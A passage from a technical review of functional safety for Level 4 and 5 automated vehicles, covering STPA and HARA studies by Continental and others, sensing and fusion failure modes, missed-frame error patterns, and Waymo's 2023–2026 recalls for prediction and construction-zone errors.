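| Wrong time or order | The braking trajectory comes a second late, or an old trajectory arrives after it and replaces it |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Updates stop halfway through the braking, or the car goes on braking after the road has cleared |

Analysts word the second of these differently. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), engineers at the carmaker BYD, ask in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* whether providing the command causes a hazard. This wording also covers commands that are correct in themselves. A trajectory that brakes hard for the slowing car may meet its specification and still be dangerous with a lorry close behind.

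The Continental team listed process model variables to find the contexts in which a command is dangerous. One variable was road type, which could be highway, parking, intersection, mountain, city or urban. A software tool called XSTAMPP combined the variables' values into a context table and reduced it to a minimal set. Such tables grow quickly. Six road types, a car that is moving or stationary, and a road with or without traffic ahead give 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 contexts. Checking each against the four ways a command can be unsafe gives 96 rows for the trajectory alone, and adding a wet or dry road doubles that to 192.

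The choice of variables limits what the analysis can find. The published road types overlap, since a city street is also urban and may contain an intersection. The published example variables include throttle position and brake friction, but not rain, snow or darkness. A Level 5 vehicle has to drive in all three conditions, so the gap is serious unless the unpublished variables fill it. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues acknowledge that STPA gives no guidance on how to choose the variables.

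### Two versions of the results

The team published two sets of totals:

| Result | Talk, September 2016 | Paper, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 26 | 24 |
| Hazards | 176 | 176 |
| Unsafe control actions | 29 | 27 |
| Scenarios | 229 | 129 |

Neither version explains the differences. Small revisions could account for two fewer accidents and two fewer unsafe control actions, but the loss of exactly 100 scenarios is harder to explain. The average falls from about eight scenarios per unsafe control action to about five. The team may have reduced its context table more strictly, or one of the figures may be a typing error. The team's slides for its May 2017 presentation of the paper, *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO26262 for developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq and Lammering, 2017), don't resolve the discrepancy. They still give 26 accidents, although the accompanying abstract gives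 24.

Both versions give the same number of hazards. The 2016 talk sorts them into nine categories and lists the accidents each category can contribute to.

| Category | Hazards | Linked accidents (of 26) | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface detection | 4 | 16 | Sensing |
| Object detection | 23 | 19 | Sensing |
| Localisation and mapping | 8 | 24 | Sensing |
| Environment model | 34 | 21 | Sensing |
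| Decision making | 30 | 21 | Planning |
| Control | 47 | 7 | Motion control and actuation |
| Data communication | 10 | 20 | Across layers |
| Defects in single control units | 5 | 19 | Across layers |
| Security | 15 | 4 | Across layers |

The grouping in the last column is not from the talk. It puts 69 hazards under sensing, 30 under decisions and 47 under control, which the talk describes as the loss of steering, braking or acceleration. The remaining 30 cut across the layers. Sensing has the most hazards only if it includes the 34 from the environment model. Because that model is the product of sensing and the input to planning, an analyst could reasonably count its hazards under the link between the two, leaving sensing with 35, fewer than control.

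A category with few hazards can still contribute to many accidents. Localisation and mapping has only 8 hazards, but the talk links it to 24 of the 26 accidents, presumably because a car that has misjudged its position can hit almost anything. The category for defects in single control units has 5 hazards, linked to 19 accidents. A team that divided its effort by number of hazards would give these two categories very little.

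Some links between categories and accidents appear to be missing, though. The control category covers loss of steering or braking, but it isn't linked to the talk's fourth accident, a sudden loss of steering or braking on a hill. The security category isn't linked to the fifth accident, which results from manipulated sensor data. If the two lists use the same numbering, as they seem to, the figure of seven accidents for control is too low.

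### From a highway crash to a requirement

Abdulkhaleq and colleagues follow one example through the whole procedure, alternating between STPA and HARA. The entries below paraphrase theirs.

| Item | Method | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Accident AC.1 | STPA | The vehicle collides with an object moving ahead on a highway |
| Hazard HA.1 | STPA | The vehicle loses steering control because it received the wrong longitudinal torque |
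| Hazardous event HE.1 | HARA | The vehicle loses steering control while driving on a highway |
| Rating | HARA | S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C |
| Safety goal SG.1 | HARA | The vehicle must not lose steering control while driving on a highway |
| Unsafe control action UCA-1 | STPA | Motion control gets no valid trajectory from the function platform while the car is "driving too fast" on a highway |
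| Causal scenario | STPA | The platform receives wrong signals from the backend because communication is lacking |
| Derived constraint | STPA | The platform shall receive correct data from the backend without delay while driving |

The methods alternate because each supplies something the other lacks. HARA needs a definition of the item, and the authors found no systematic way to write one in ISO 26262. The STPA control structure provides this definition: the function platform is the item, and the arrows to and from it are its interfaces. STPA also gives HARA a list of hazards that includes bad interactions between parts that each work correctly. HARA then rates the hazards, which STPA cannot do. HARA's analysis of driving situations also gives STPA contexts for the unsafe control actions, such as "on a highway", and values for the process model variables. Finally, the causal scenarios and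 constraints go into the functional safety concept, the part of the ISO 26262 process that sets out what the design must do to meet its safety goals.

This division of labour is sensible and lets engineers trace a path from a crash to a requirement on a particular link, but several steps in the published example are weak.

HA.1 mixes a hazard, the loss of steering, with one of its causes, a wrong longitudinal torque. STPA leaves causes to the last step so that analysts can look for all of them. An engineer who takes HA.1 as written may guard against bad torque data and overlook a jammed steering motor. The cause is also strange because longitudinal torque makes a car speed up or slow down. A wrong torque could cause a loss of steering if hard braking or acceleration used up the tyres' grip, but the authors mention no such mechanism. Another published hazard, in which the vehicle receives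 wrong environment model data, is also better treated as a cause. Without causes, the list would have had fewer than 176 hazards.

UCA-1 applies only to a car that is "driving too fast", although a missing trajectory is also dangerous at a lawful speed. The paper's matching constraint omits that condition and requires a valid trajectory throughout highway driving, but the version in the slides by Abdulkhaleq and Lammering keeps it. Read literally, that version applies only to a car that is already speeding.

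In the causal scenario, a lack of communication produces wrong signals, but a broken connection normally produces missing or outdated data. Wrong data tends to have other causes. Engineers can detect missing data with a timeout but need a plausibility check to detect wrong data, so this scenario should lead to two requirements.

The derived constraint is the weakest part. No carmaker can ensure that a vehicle receives correct data without delay in a tunnel or a valley with no mobile coverage. An earlier constraint in the same paper, that the vehicle "must receive correct data all the time", is also impossible to meet. Both constrain the incoming data instead of the car, which engineers can design. If the derived constraint also inherited ASIL C from the safety goal, as requirements normally do under ISO 26262, the rating would apply to a mobile network that the carmaker doesn't run.

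The example is still valuable because it shows that a vehicle with this design could crash because the backend stopped sending data. A designer could implement and test a requirement such as this invented one: "If backend data are missing, late or implausible for more than 0.2 seconds, the platform shall continue on the vehicle's own data or bring it to a minimal risk condition." At 30 metres per second, the car travels 6 metres in 0.2 seconds, and engineers can check whether the gap to the car ahead allows for that.

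The rating is also sensitive to the exposure class, since a higher class would give ASIL D. The paper also uses the label SC.1 or SC-1 for three different constraints, which makes the analysis harder to follow.

The authors acknowledge that STPA and HARA start from different assumptions, that a direct mapping between them would require changes to the terms of both, and that turning STPA results into a functional safety concept takes a high level of expertise in each. In 2016 they named the completeness of the hazard list as an open problem. They also conclude that STPA is "effective and efficient", but offer no evidence beyond the results themselves. They report no working hours and no comparison with FMEA or a fault tree on the same architecture. They left a trial with Continental's safety engineers to future work.

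The worked example doesn't show STPA's main advantage either. Proponents value the method for finding accidents in which every part works, but the example is about lost communication. *Missing no Interaction*, a study of Continental's automated driving system Cruising Chauffeur, uses STPA to look for hazardous interactions that occur without malfunctions.

### A comparison with a carmaker's own analysis

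Kölln's doctoral thesis at the University of Magdeburg, *Eignung und Anwendung der Gefahrenanalyse STPA zur Erarbeitung eines umfassenden Sicherheitsnachweises* (2023), applied STPA to Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. Unlike the Continental study, which covered a different design, it also compared the resulting requirements with the safety goals from BMW's HARA for Urban Pilot, a driving function for Levels 4 and 5. BMW's analysts had found their hazards through brainstorming, expert judgement and HAZOP, a method that uses guide words to look for deviations from the intended behaviour.

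Kölln reports that her analysis missed one BMW safety goal, a speed limit for teleoperation, in which a person drives the vehicle remotely. She found that moving from Level 4 to Level 5 simplifies the control structure, because the vehicle and a driver no longer hand control to each other, and adds new control loops only for teleoperation. The missed goal therefore belongs to the only part of the structure that was new at Level 5. She could have found it with STPA, for instance by asking when a remote driver's command to accelerate is unsafe, but the method doesn't guarantee that an analyst will ask the right question in every context.

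Kölln's analysis also raised topics that BMW's did not contain. Within functional safety, these included the order and compatibility of messages, the sequence of software updates, and communication with people near the vehicle. Other topics were maintenance, access rights and conduct after a crash. Some of the requirements raise problems without solving them. The vehicle must distinguish objects it may drive over, such as a plastic sheet, from those it should avoid, such as a brick, because braking fully for the sheet could be more dangerous than driving over it. The vehicle must also stop after hitting a person, but a collision that badly injures a pedestrian may barely mark the car, and a falling branch should not trigger the same response. Kölln wrote both requirements for the Level 4 vehicle, but a Level 5 vehicle would face the same problems.

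The comparison favours STPA in some respects. BMW's HARA covered only functional safety, so it would not contain requirements on security or misuse. It was also an early version, and Kölln had only its safety goals, which are broader than STPA requirements. She had to judge which requirements matched which goals, so she gave no match rate. Her review was also not fully independent of the Continental study, because Stefan Wagner, who co-wrote that study, was an examiner of her thesis. Her results are still better evidence than the Continental totals, because she identified a specific thing that STPA missed and specific topics that BMW's HARA lacked.

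The analysis took about 560 hours over five rounds, plus about 593 hours to learn the method. BMW's experts estimated that their HARA had taken much longer, but nobody had timed it in the same way. Kölln spent 36 per cent of the working time finding unsafe control actions, 42 per cent deriving requirements and 4 per cent modelling the control structure.

She also lists as a strength of STPA that people without long experience can use it well, since it makes them go through the commands systematically. But she lists as a weakness that the results depend strongly on how the analyst thinks. Both may be true, because analysts using STPA follow set questions about each command but decide for themselves which commands and contexts to include in the model.

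### How the model shapes the findings

The rest of the analysis depends on the control structure, though the structure may take little time to draw. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy Omnex worked on a Level 3 highway pilot. They used three controllers: a strategic one for the goal of the trip, a tactical one for manoeuvres, and an operational one that follows the trajectory. Unlike the Continental structure, theirs separates choosing a trajectory from deciding where to go.

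They found 13 system-level hazards, compared with Continental's 176. A highway pilot has less to do than a Level 5 vehicle, but much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as a hazard. The highway pilot team's preliminary results cover only the strategic and operational controllers, although they consider the tactical controller the most critical to the feature's safety.

Yang and colleagues argue that a good control structure makes completeness possible in theory. They say analysts should derive scenarios from the interaction between the vehicle and its environment, rather than start with a list of scenarios that could be endless. Ahlbrecht and colleagues hold that nobody can guarantee completeness for an automated vehicle in an open context. Their position is stronger for Level 5, because analysts can derive from a control structure only the scenarios that its elements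 and variables can express. For example, if the model doesn't include snow, they can't derive a scenario in which snow hides a kerb.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. This structure should help a team notice a missing cause for a command it has already listed, but is less likely to reveal a road condition that nobody included in the model.

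Another source of confusion is vocabulary, and Ahlbrecht and colleagues match the terms of STPA to those of ISO 21448:

| STPA | ISO 21448 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Harm | A loss can be anything of value, while harm means injury to people |
| Hazard | Hazard | STPA defines it more narrowly, as a state of the system |
| Context of the unsafe control action | Scenario condition | Triggering conditions are a separate matter |
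| Unsafe control action | Hazardous behaviour | The two match only if the action is one by the whole vehicle |
| Causal factor | Triggering condition or functional insufficiency | Causal factors also include other causes, such as broken parts |

Under the mapping, UCA-1 in the Continental example is not yet a hazardous behaviour, because a missing trajectory is an event inside the car. The hazardous behaviour is what the car then does, perhaps continuing at full speed towards slower traffic. The mapping also requires the analyst to identify why the car lost contact with the backend. If the car's radio has failed, the cause is a fault and belongs under ISO 26262. If the car has entered a tunnel, the radio is working as designed, so the tunnel is a triggering condition and the functional insufficiency is a planner that cannot operate without the backend.

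STPA does not set priorities, so Zhong and colleagues apply HARA's severity, exposure and controllability ratings to the unsafe control actions. Engineers can then focus on finding the causes of the most serious ones. The Continental procedure instead rated the hazards before looking for unsafe control actions.

Lyu, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *AV-SLAF*, combine STPA with cause tree analysis, which arranges causes in branches, and with models of the algorithms inside each module. They also build layers of operating conditions into the control structure. In a case study of autonomous port vehicles, they found 84 pairs of a performance limitation and a condition that triggers it, and drew part of a cause tree for planning and control. They examine the planner in more detail than the Continental team's level 0 analysis does. But port traffic is much less varied than traffic on public roads,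 so the study provides little evidence about whether the approach would remain manageable at Level 5.

### Suppliers, parts and the older methods

Carmakers buy many subsystems from other companies, which makes it difficult to analyse a vehicle as a whole. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) interviewed 14 safety experts from the Swedish car industry for *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*. Twelve said that carmakers and suppliers do not share all their technical details. Twelve also said that a subsystem supplier does not receive the definition of the complete function, and eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of scenarios. A camera supplier without this information cannot identify the vehicle's hazards or draw the whole control structure.

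Nouri and colleagues criticise the paper behind Continental's 2016 talk for assuming that everyone can see inside every module. They propose Sub-STPA, a version for suppliers. The supplier starts from the safety requirements the carmaker gives it and models only its own subsystem. In their vision system example, this reduces the diagram from eight elements to two. Of the 14 experts who saw both versions without labels, 11 recommended Sub-STPA for such a supplier.

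The experts were judging a hypothetical example, so their preference shows that the proposal suits the way companies work, but not whether it finds the hazards. The proposal also weakens STPA's main strength, finding dangerous interactions, because a supplier that models two elements cannot see how the other six use its output. If the camera supplier reports an uncertain object as "unknown" and the data fusion team treats "unknown" as "nothing there", each team's analysis may look sound. The carmaker has to find that mismatch, and can do so only if the suppliers disclose what their messages mean.

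Nouri and colleagues note that SAE's recommended practice J3187 (2022) favours fault trees or a design FMEA over STPA for subsystems. Kölln's experience supports that advice. She found that STPA loses its advantage as the analysis becomes more detailed, that it does not rank the requirements it produces, and that some of those requirements contradict each other. It also gave her no systematic way to find common-cause failures, although she says the same of the traditional methods. A control structure shows which components control others, so it can easily omit a shared power supply, which controls none.

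Zhong and colleagues rate FMEA as excellent on component reliability and STPA as medium. On interactions between components, they rate STPA as excellent and both fault trees and FMEA as poor. These ratings are the judgements of engineers who were proposing an STPA procedure, not measurements. Schönemann and colleagues count interactions as a strength of fault trees. The two views are partly compatible, because a fault tree represents how known failures combine, while STPA helps analysts identify dangerous commands.

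Kölln recommends combining STPA for the vehicle and its surroundings with FMEA for the details. She also suggests that an STPA requirement could provide the top event that every fault tree needs. For the slowing car, STPA might produce the requirement that the platform provide a braking trajectory in time. A fault tree could then start from "no braking trajectory in time" and work down to the failures and combinations of failures that would cause it. An FMEA of the radar could add the frozen reading.

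## How can sensing fail?

Sensing fails when the environment model differs from the street in a way that affects planning. The difference can arise at any step from the sensor to the model, and later steps can seldom recover information lost earlier. In Continental's list, 69 of the 176 hazards fall under sensing, and nearly half of those 69 are in the environment model.

### Faults, limits and gaps along the chain

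Detection finds objects in a single frame (one camera image or lidar scan). Tracking links the detections of one object from frame to frame, so the vehicle can estimate the object's speed and record its history. At each step, a part can break, working equipment can reach its limit, or the specification can omit something. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Step | Hardware fault | Performance limit | Specification gap |
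|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor | The lidar's motor stops | Low sun dazzles the camera | The required range assumes 100 km/h on roads where people drive at 130 |
| Detection | A memory error corrupts the detector's settings | The detector misses a person carrying a large sheet of cardboard | The list of object classes has no entry for a fallen tree |
| Fusion | A clock fault puts the wrong times on radar readings | The software merges a cyclist with the van beside her | No rule covers an object that only one sensor reports |
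| Tracking | A failing processor drops updates | The software confuses two pedestrians who cross paths | The software deletes an object after too short a gap in detections |
| Localisation | A wheel-speed sensor fails | The estimated position drifts in a long tunnel | The method needs lane markings, which snow can cover |
| Environment model | A memory fault leaves old cells in the grid | The cells are too coarse to show a kerb | The model cannot represent a lane closed by cones |

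Hardware faults are usually the easiest to catch, because a device can check its own voltage, temperature and message counter. These checks don't catch a detector that overlooks a pedestrian, because it still sends a correctly formatted message, even though the message wrongly reports an empty road. Gaps in the specification are even harder to find by testing, since engineers write most tests from the specification.

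A sensing error can also reach the planner as a different kind of error. If a clock fault mistimes a radar reading by a tenth of a second, a car approaching at 30 metres per second appears 3 metres from its true position. If localisation gets the vehicle's own heading wrong by one degree, an object 100 metres ahead appears 1.7 metres to the side, about half a lane. The planner may then place a stopped car in the next lane, although the detector measured its distance correctly. Tracking can also discard an object's history when the detector reclassifies the object, which contributed to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

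The last failure in the table can occur without any measurement error. If the environment model stores cones only as separate obstacles, it represents the space between them as drivable. Every cone's position is correct, but the model does not record that the lane is closed.

### Missed objects and phantom objects

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, define the two basic detection errors by distance. Their detector reports the distance to the nearest object ahead, or its maximum range if it detects nothing. In a false negative, or missed object, the detector reports its maximum range when an object is closer. In a false positive, or phantom object, it reports a shorter distance when the road is clear.

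If the sensors miss an object, the car can crash into it. The car can also brake hard for an object that isn't there and be hit from behind.

Reducing missed detections tends to increase false detections, and vice versa. A detector typically gives each candidate object a score, and developers choose the threshold above which the software accepts it. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes and a cloud of steam from a manhole both score 0.4. The software accepts both at a threshold of 0.3 and rejects both at 0.5, so separating them requires a better sensor or detector.

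Developers face the same conflict in sensor fusion, where they must decide how many sensors have to agree. Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 real objects and detects a nonexistent object in 1 of every 1,000 empty scenes, and that these errors are independent.

| Rule for accepting an object | Missed, per million objects | Phantoms, per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor reports it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
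| Either of two sensors reports it | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both of two sensors report it | 1,999 | 1 |
| At least two of three sensors report it | 3 | 3 |

A second sensor makes the car much better at one task and about twice as bad at the other. A third sensor improves both, but only if the sensors' errors are independent.

Tracking can also produce phantom objects. Many trackers keep an object for several frames after its last detection, in case the detector has lost it only briefly. This bridges short gaps, but when the object has actually gone, the tracker still reports it for those frames.

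Developers can reduce the conflict by making the car's response depend on the strength of the evidence. A car that slows gently for a possible pedestrian gains time to check again with its sensors and is less likely to surprise the driver behind than one that brakes fully.

### How many missed frames make a crash?

A single missed frame is almost always harmless, because the car can brake slightly harder afterwards. Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo, and Kuwajima, of the parts maker Denso, argue that ISO 21448 lacks the concepts to express this. Their error model, STEAM, adds sequences of errors to the standard's chain from insufficiency to harm. A "hazardous error pattern" is a class of such sequences, for example 19 or more missed frames out of 150. Their method, MoSAFE, calculates the pattern for a particular scenario:

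1. Engineers model the scenario and the intended driving, and check that the car is safe when nothing goes wrong.
2. They interrupt the braking in the model and calculate how long an interruption causes a crash, and how severe a crash.
3. They work backwards through the planner and the tracker to find the input errors that would cause that interruption. If the exact set is too hard to calculate, they use a larger set that certainly contains it.
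4. They test the detector, a neural network too complex for this kind of calculation, to estimate how often it produces such a pattern in those conditions.
5. They compare the resulting risk with the limit they have set.

In the worked example, a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and should stop 5 metres short after 15 seconds, or 150 frames at ten frames a second. Whenever the system stops detecting the vehicle, the car stops braking and accelerates back towards 15 metres per second. When the system detects the vehicle again, the car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared.

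| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Highest possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 seconds | No contact | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 seconds | 19 km/h | S0, no injuries |
| 2.29 to 2.76 seconds | 28 km/h | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 seconds | 37 km/h | S2 |
| 3.57 to 7.83 seconds | 54 km/h | S3 |

With fewer than 19 missed frames, then, no crash can result from the misses, whenever they occur. (For S3 the paper gives the equivalent limit as 36 frames in one place and 35 in another.)

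If the car misses 19 or more frames, whether it crashes depends on when it misses them. In one of the paper's cases, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, but a single 2.39-second interruption at the wrong moment causes an impact at the same speed. The equations show that the car is most vulnerable late in its approach, when it has slowed to about 2.5 metres per second and is some 8 metres from the obstacle. An interruption of 1.97 seconds (19 or 20 frames) starting then is just enough to cause contact. By contrast, the car could miss the obstacle for the first 6.8 seconds (68 frames), then brake fully and still stop more than a metre short.

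This is why average detection accuracy is a poor measure of safety. Suppose the car makes this approach 100 times with a detector that finds the vehicle in 99 per cent of frames. The detector misses 150 of the 15,000 frames. If the misses are spread evenly, each approach has only one or two, and there is no crash. If they fall in six approaches, at 25 frames each, all six could end in a crash at up to 28 km/h. Misses are likely to cluster because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever hides the vehicle in one frame is likely to hide it in the next. Nineteen misses in one approach would be practically impossible if each frame were independent. An average also gives a parked car on a side street the same weight as a pedestrian in the car's path, and gives very little weight to rare conditions.

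Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested their calculation on a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. The system used a lidar detector and a tracker that bridged gaps of 9 frames, and it normally stopped within 56 frames. Their model predicted that the system could safely miss 7 frames, or 16 if it had already detected the vehicle, because the tracker would cover the other 9. They then deleted between 23 and 27 consecutive detections at the worst moment and ran each case 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missing frames, crashed in 17 per cent of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27.

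The prediction of 16 was conservative, mainly because the model assumed full acceleration during the gap and the simulated car accelerated less. But 100 runs without a crash are also consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 3 per cent, so calling 23 frames "safe" slightly overstates the result. More importantly, the researchers deleted the detections deliberately, so the experiment shows how many misses this system can tolerate in one scenario but not how often a real detector produces that many.

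Some sensing errors matter much less than missed objects. In the same example, cutting the requested braking by 14 per cent throughout made the car stop less than 2.5 centimetres beyond its target. Reading the car's own speed about 7 per cent too low would reduce the braking by that much. The planner recalculates as the obstacle gets closer, so it corrects a steady error of this size, but it cannot correct for an obstacle missing from its data.

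Czarnecki and Kuwajima also disagree with the ISO 21448 method, in which engineers identify triggering conditions such as fog. They argue that this may be impossible for a neural network, which can miss an object because of its background or because of image noise that nobody can describe. They would divide driving into categories of weather, road and object, and measure the rate of dangerous sequences in each. This is a reasonable way to estimate risk, but engineers will find a detector harder to fix if they don't know why it failed.

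### When two sensors miss the same object

Suppose two sensing channels each miss an object once in 1,000 encounters, where a miss means a run of errors long enough to be dangerous. Either channel alone can make the car brake. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the object once in a million encounters (0.001 × 0.001).

Suppose two sensing channels each miss in 0.001 of encounters, and 5 per cent of each channel's misses come from a shared cause, such as fog, that defeats both at once. The shared cause makes both channels miss in 0.05 × 0.001 of encounters, or 50 in a million. The remaining misses coincide by chance in (0.95 × 0.001)² of encounters, or 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the rate if the channels failed independently.

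The arithmetic also shows which improvements are worth making:

| Design | Encounters in which every channel misses, per million |
|---|---|
| Two channels, no shared cause | 1 |
| Two channels, 5 per cent of misses shared | 51 |
| The same, with half as many separate misses | 50 |
| The same, plus a third channel that the shared cause also defeats | 50 |
| Two channels, with half as many shared misses | 26 |
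| Two channels, plus an independent third that the shared cause does not affect | 0.05 |

Two sensing channels can miss the same object more often than their overall miss rates suggest, even if their misses are independent in any given weather. Suppose fog is present in 1 per cent of encounters, and each channel independently misses 5 per cent of objects in fog and 0.05 per cent in clear air. Each channel's overall miss rate is about 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates predicts about 1 joint miss per million encounters. The actual figure is about 25 per million, nearly all of them in fog, because fog degrades both channels at once.

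Sensors that rely on similar physics are likely to share causes of failure. Cameras and lidar both depend on light, so fog, spray and dirt can impair both. Radar uses much longer waves that pass through fog more easily, but it tends to have trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge or a sign. Sensors that rely on different physics can still fail together if their detectors share training data. If nobody labelled an overturned trailer in the recordings, the camera and lidar detectors may both fail to recognise one, even in clear weather.

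These are reasons to suspect that a pair of sensors may fail together, but the 5 per cent figure is invented. To measure the real figure, engineers have to record both sensors' output in the same encounters and compare it with what was actually there. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest defining error patterns that cover camera and lidar together, but their own experiment used a single lidar detector. Evidence from the road in 2026 concerns a different shared cause of failure, the software that every car in a fleet runs.

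### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 of its Level 4 robotaxis because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, lists 13 incidents:

- On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, which it did not recognise, into a construction zone.
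- On 19 April, there were five more events of the same kind in Phoenix.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

The report attributes the defect to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning failure and the second a sensing failure. The Phoenix events look like sensing failures, since the cars did not recognise the signs. Road crews had planned those closures in advance, so up-to-date map data could have warned the cars before any sensor detected a sign. The report does not establish how far sensing or planning contributed to the Bay Area events. A car may have had no representation of the closure, or it may have represented it and ranked another hazard higher.

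Seven cars making the same mistake on one day is a common-cause failure across a fleet. Seven human drivers might also misread a confusing row of cones, but they differ in experience and attention, whereas the cars share their software. The report contains no results for individual sensors, so it does not show which sensors failed together.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing is a graded response that is useful even when the evidence is weak. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote staff assist a car that enters a zone anyway.

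The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that California restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November and that the company then withdrew from freeways in all its markets. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

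The count of 11 incidents in 40 days is close to the 13 that Waymo listed for a similar period in the spring. The comparison is weak evidence of whether the June software helped, because the fleet had grown and the number of freeway miles may have changed. The new incidents do show that the remedy was not sufficient, though they may have different causes from the old ones.

### No conditions to exclude

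Czarnecki and Kuwajima give three remedies for a detector that produces too many dangerous error sequences. Developers can improve the detector, make the planner and other later steps more tolerant of its errors, or restrict the design domain to exclude the conditions that cause them. Waymo used the third remedy when it stopped driving on freeways. It had also used it in April, after an empty robotaxi detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed but did not stop. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

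In the fog example, an operator that keeps its cars off the road in fog reduces joint misses from 25 per million encounters to about 0.25 without changing any sensors. A Level 5 vehicle cannot use that remedy wherever a competent human could still drive, so its developer has to achieve the same reduction with better equipment or more cautious driving.

An automated car can partly compensate for weak sensing by slowing down, and engineers can calculate how much it must slow. Suppose that in fog the sensors detect obstacles 50 metres ahead, the car takes half a second to react and it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It can then stop in time from about 78 km/h. If it must also tolerate a full second of missed frames after the obstacle comes into range, the limit falls to about 62 km/h. The planner can't keep lowering the speed to make up for weak sensors, because a car that drives much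 more slowly than the traffic around it may create a danger from behind.

Differences between roads and between countries can make sensing harder, as weather does. A lane closure may be marked by a row of cones in one country and by a few branches laid across the lane in another, and a Level 5 vehicle has to recognise both. Advance notice of planned roadworks won't help when a crew has just closed a lane after a crash, and remote staff can't assist where there is no mobile signal.

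Sensing performance is also harder to measure at Level 5 because the vehicle must handle such a wide range of conditions. Suppose developers sort driving into 10 types of object, 8 of weather, 6 of lighting and 20 of road, which gives 9,600 combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of dangerous misses in each combination is below 1 in 1,000 encounters, they need about 3,000 encounters per combination without such a miss, or nearly 29 million in all. A Level 4 developer can exclude combinations that its cars will never encounter, but a Level 5 developer must keep nearly all of them. The list also omits any type of object or road that the developers didn't think to include.

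## How can planning fail?

Planning fails when the vehicle makes a dangerous plan from an adequate model of its environment. Analysts can separate planning errors from sensing errors by asking whether the vehicle would still have made a dangerous plan if that model had been perfect. If so, planning is at fault. Public incident records seldom contain enough detail for this test.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, uses the term "nominal safety" for the ability to make safe decisions when hardware and software run without error. A vehicle with excellent functional safety can still crash because its decision logic is bad. The later standard ISO 21448 addresses many of the same problems.

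| Function | What it decides | How it goes wrong | Analysis most likely to find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object prediction | Where other road users may go in the next few seconds | Expects the wrong path, or leaves out a plausible one | ISO 21448 analysis of unusual road users; FMEA for missing or old forecasts |
| Driving strategy | Which manoeuvre to perform | Lacks a traffic rule, or ranks two rules wrongly | STPA, by asking when each manoeuvre is unsafe; ISO 21448 review of the specification |
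| Trajectory planning | The exact path and speed | Leaves no safe continuation, or delivers the plan too late | STPA for timing; tests of computing time in crowded scenes; mathematical proof |

STPA finds strategy errors only if the control structure shows the strategy as a separate controller, which Continental's level 0 structure did not.

### Predicting what others will do

Prediction software cannot determine what a cyclist intends, so it typically produces several possible paths and gives each a probability. For a cyclist approaching a parked van, it might give a 90 per cent chance that she will wait behind the van and a 10 per cent chance that she will pull out into the car's lane. If the planner considers only the likelier path, it will plan for the wrong one in one such encounter in ten, even though the probabilities are correct. If the software leaves out the second path, the planner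 receives no input that would make it allow for that path.

A planner can also fail by being too cautious. If it guarded against every conceivable path, it would never find a safe moment to drive, because any oncoming car could swerve across the centre line. Developers therefore have to decide which behaviour is reasonable to expect.

Two Level 4 Waymo robotaxis made a prediction error in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup was angled so that it stuck out into the travel lane to the right. An empty robotaxi approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second empty robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

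Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the regulator NHTSA, confirms the prediction error and adds that the pickup's rearmost axle had a large steering angle, so the pickup did not follow in the truck's track. Waymo updated all 444 recalled vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

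Both documents come from Waymo, and neither gives the path that the software predicted for the pickup. The software may have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction it was pointing and so clear the lane. Neither document explains why the cars did not brake for an object already partly in their lane. A second check based on the pickup's measured position, rather than its predicted path, might have slowed the cars in time.

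Prediction and planning are harder to test than sensing. Engineers can test a new detector on a recorded drive because the detector's output doesn't affect what happened on the street. But a new planner would have moved the car differently, and the recording doesn't show how other people would have reacted.

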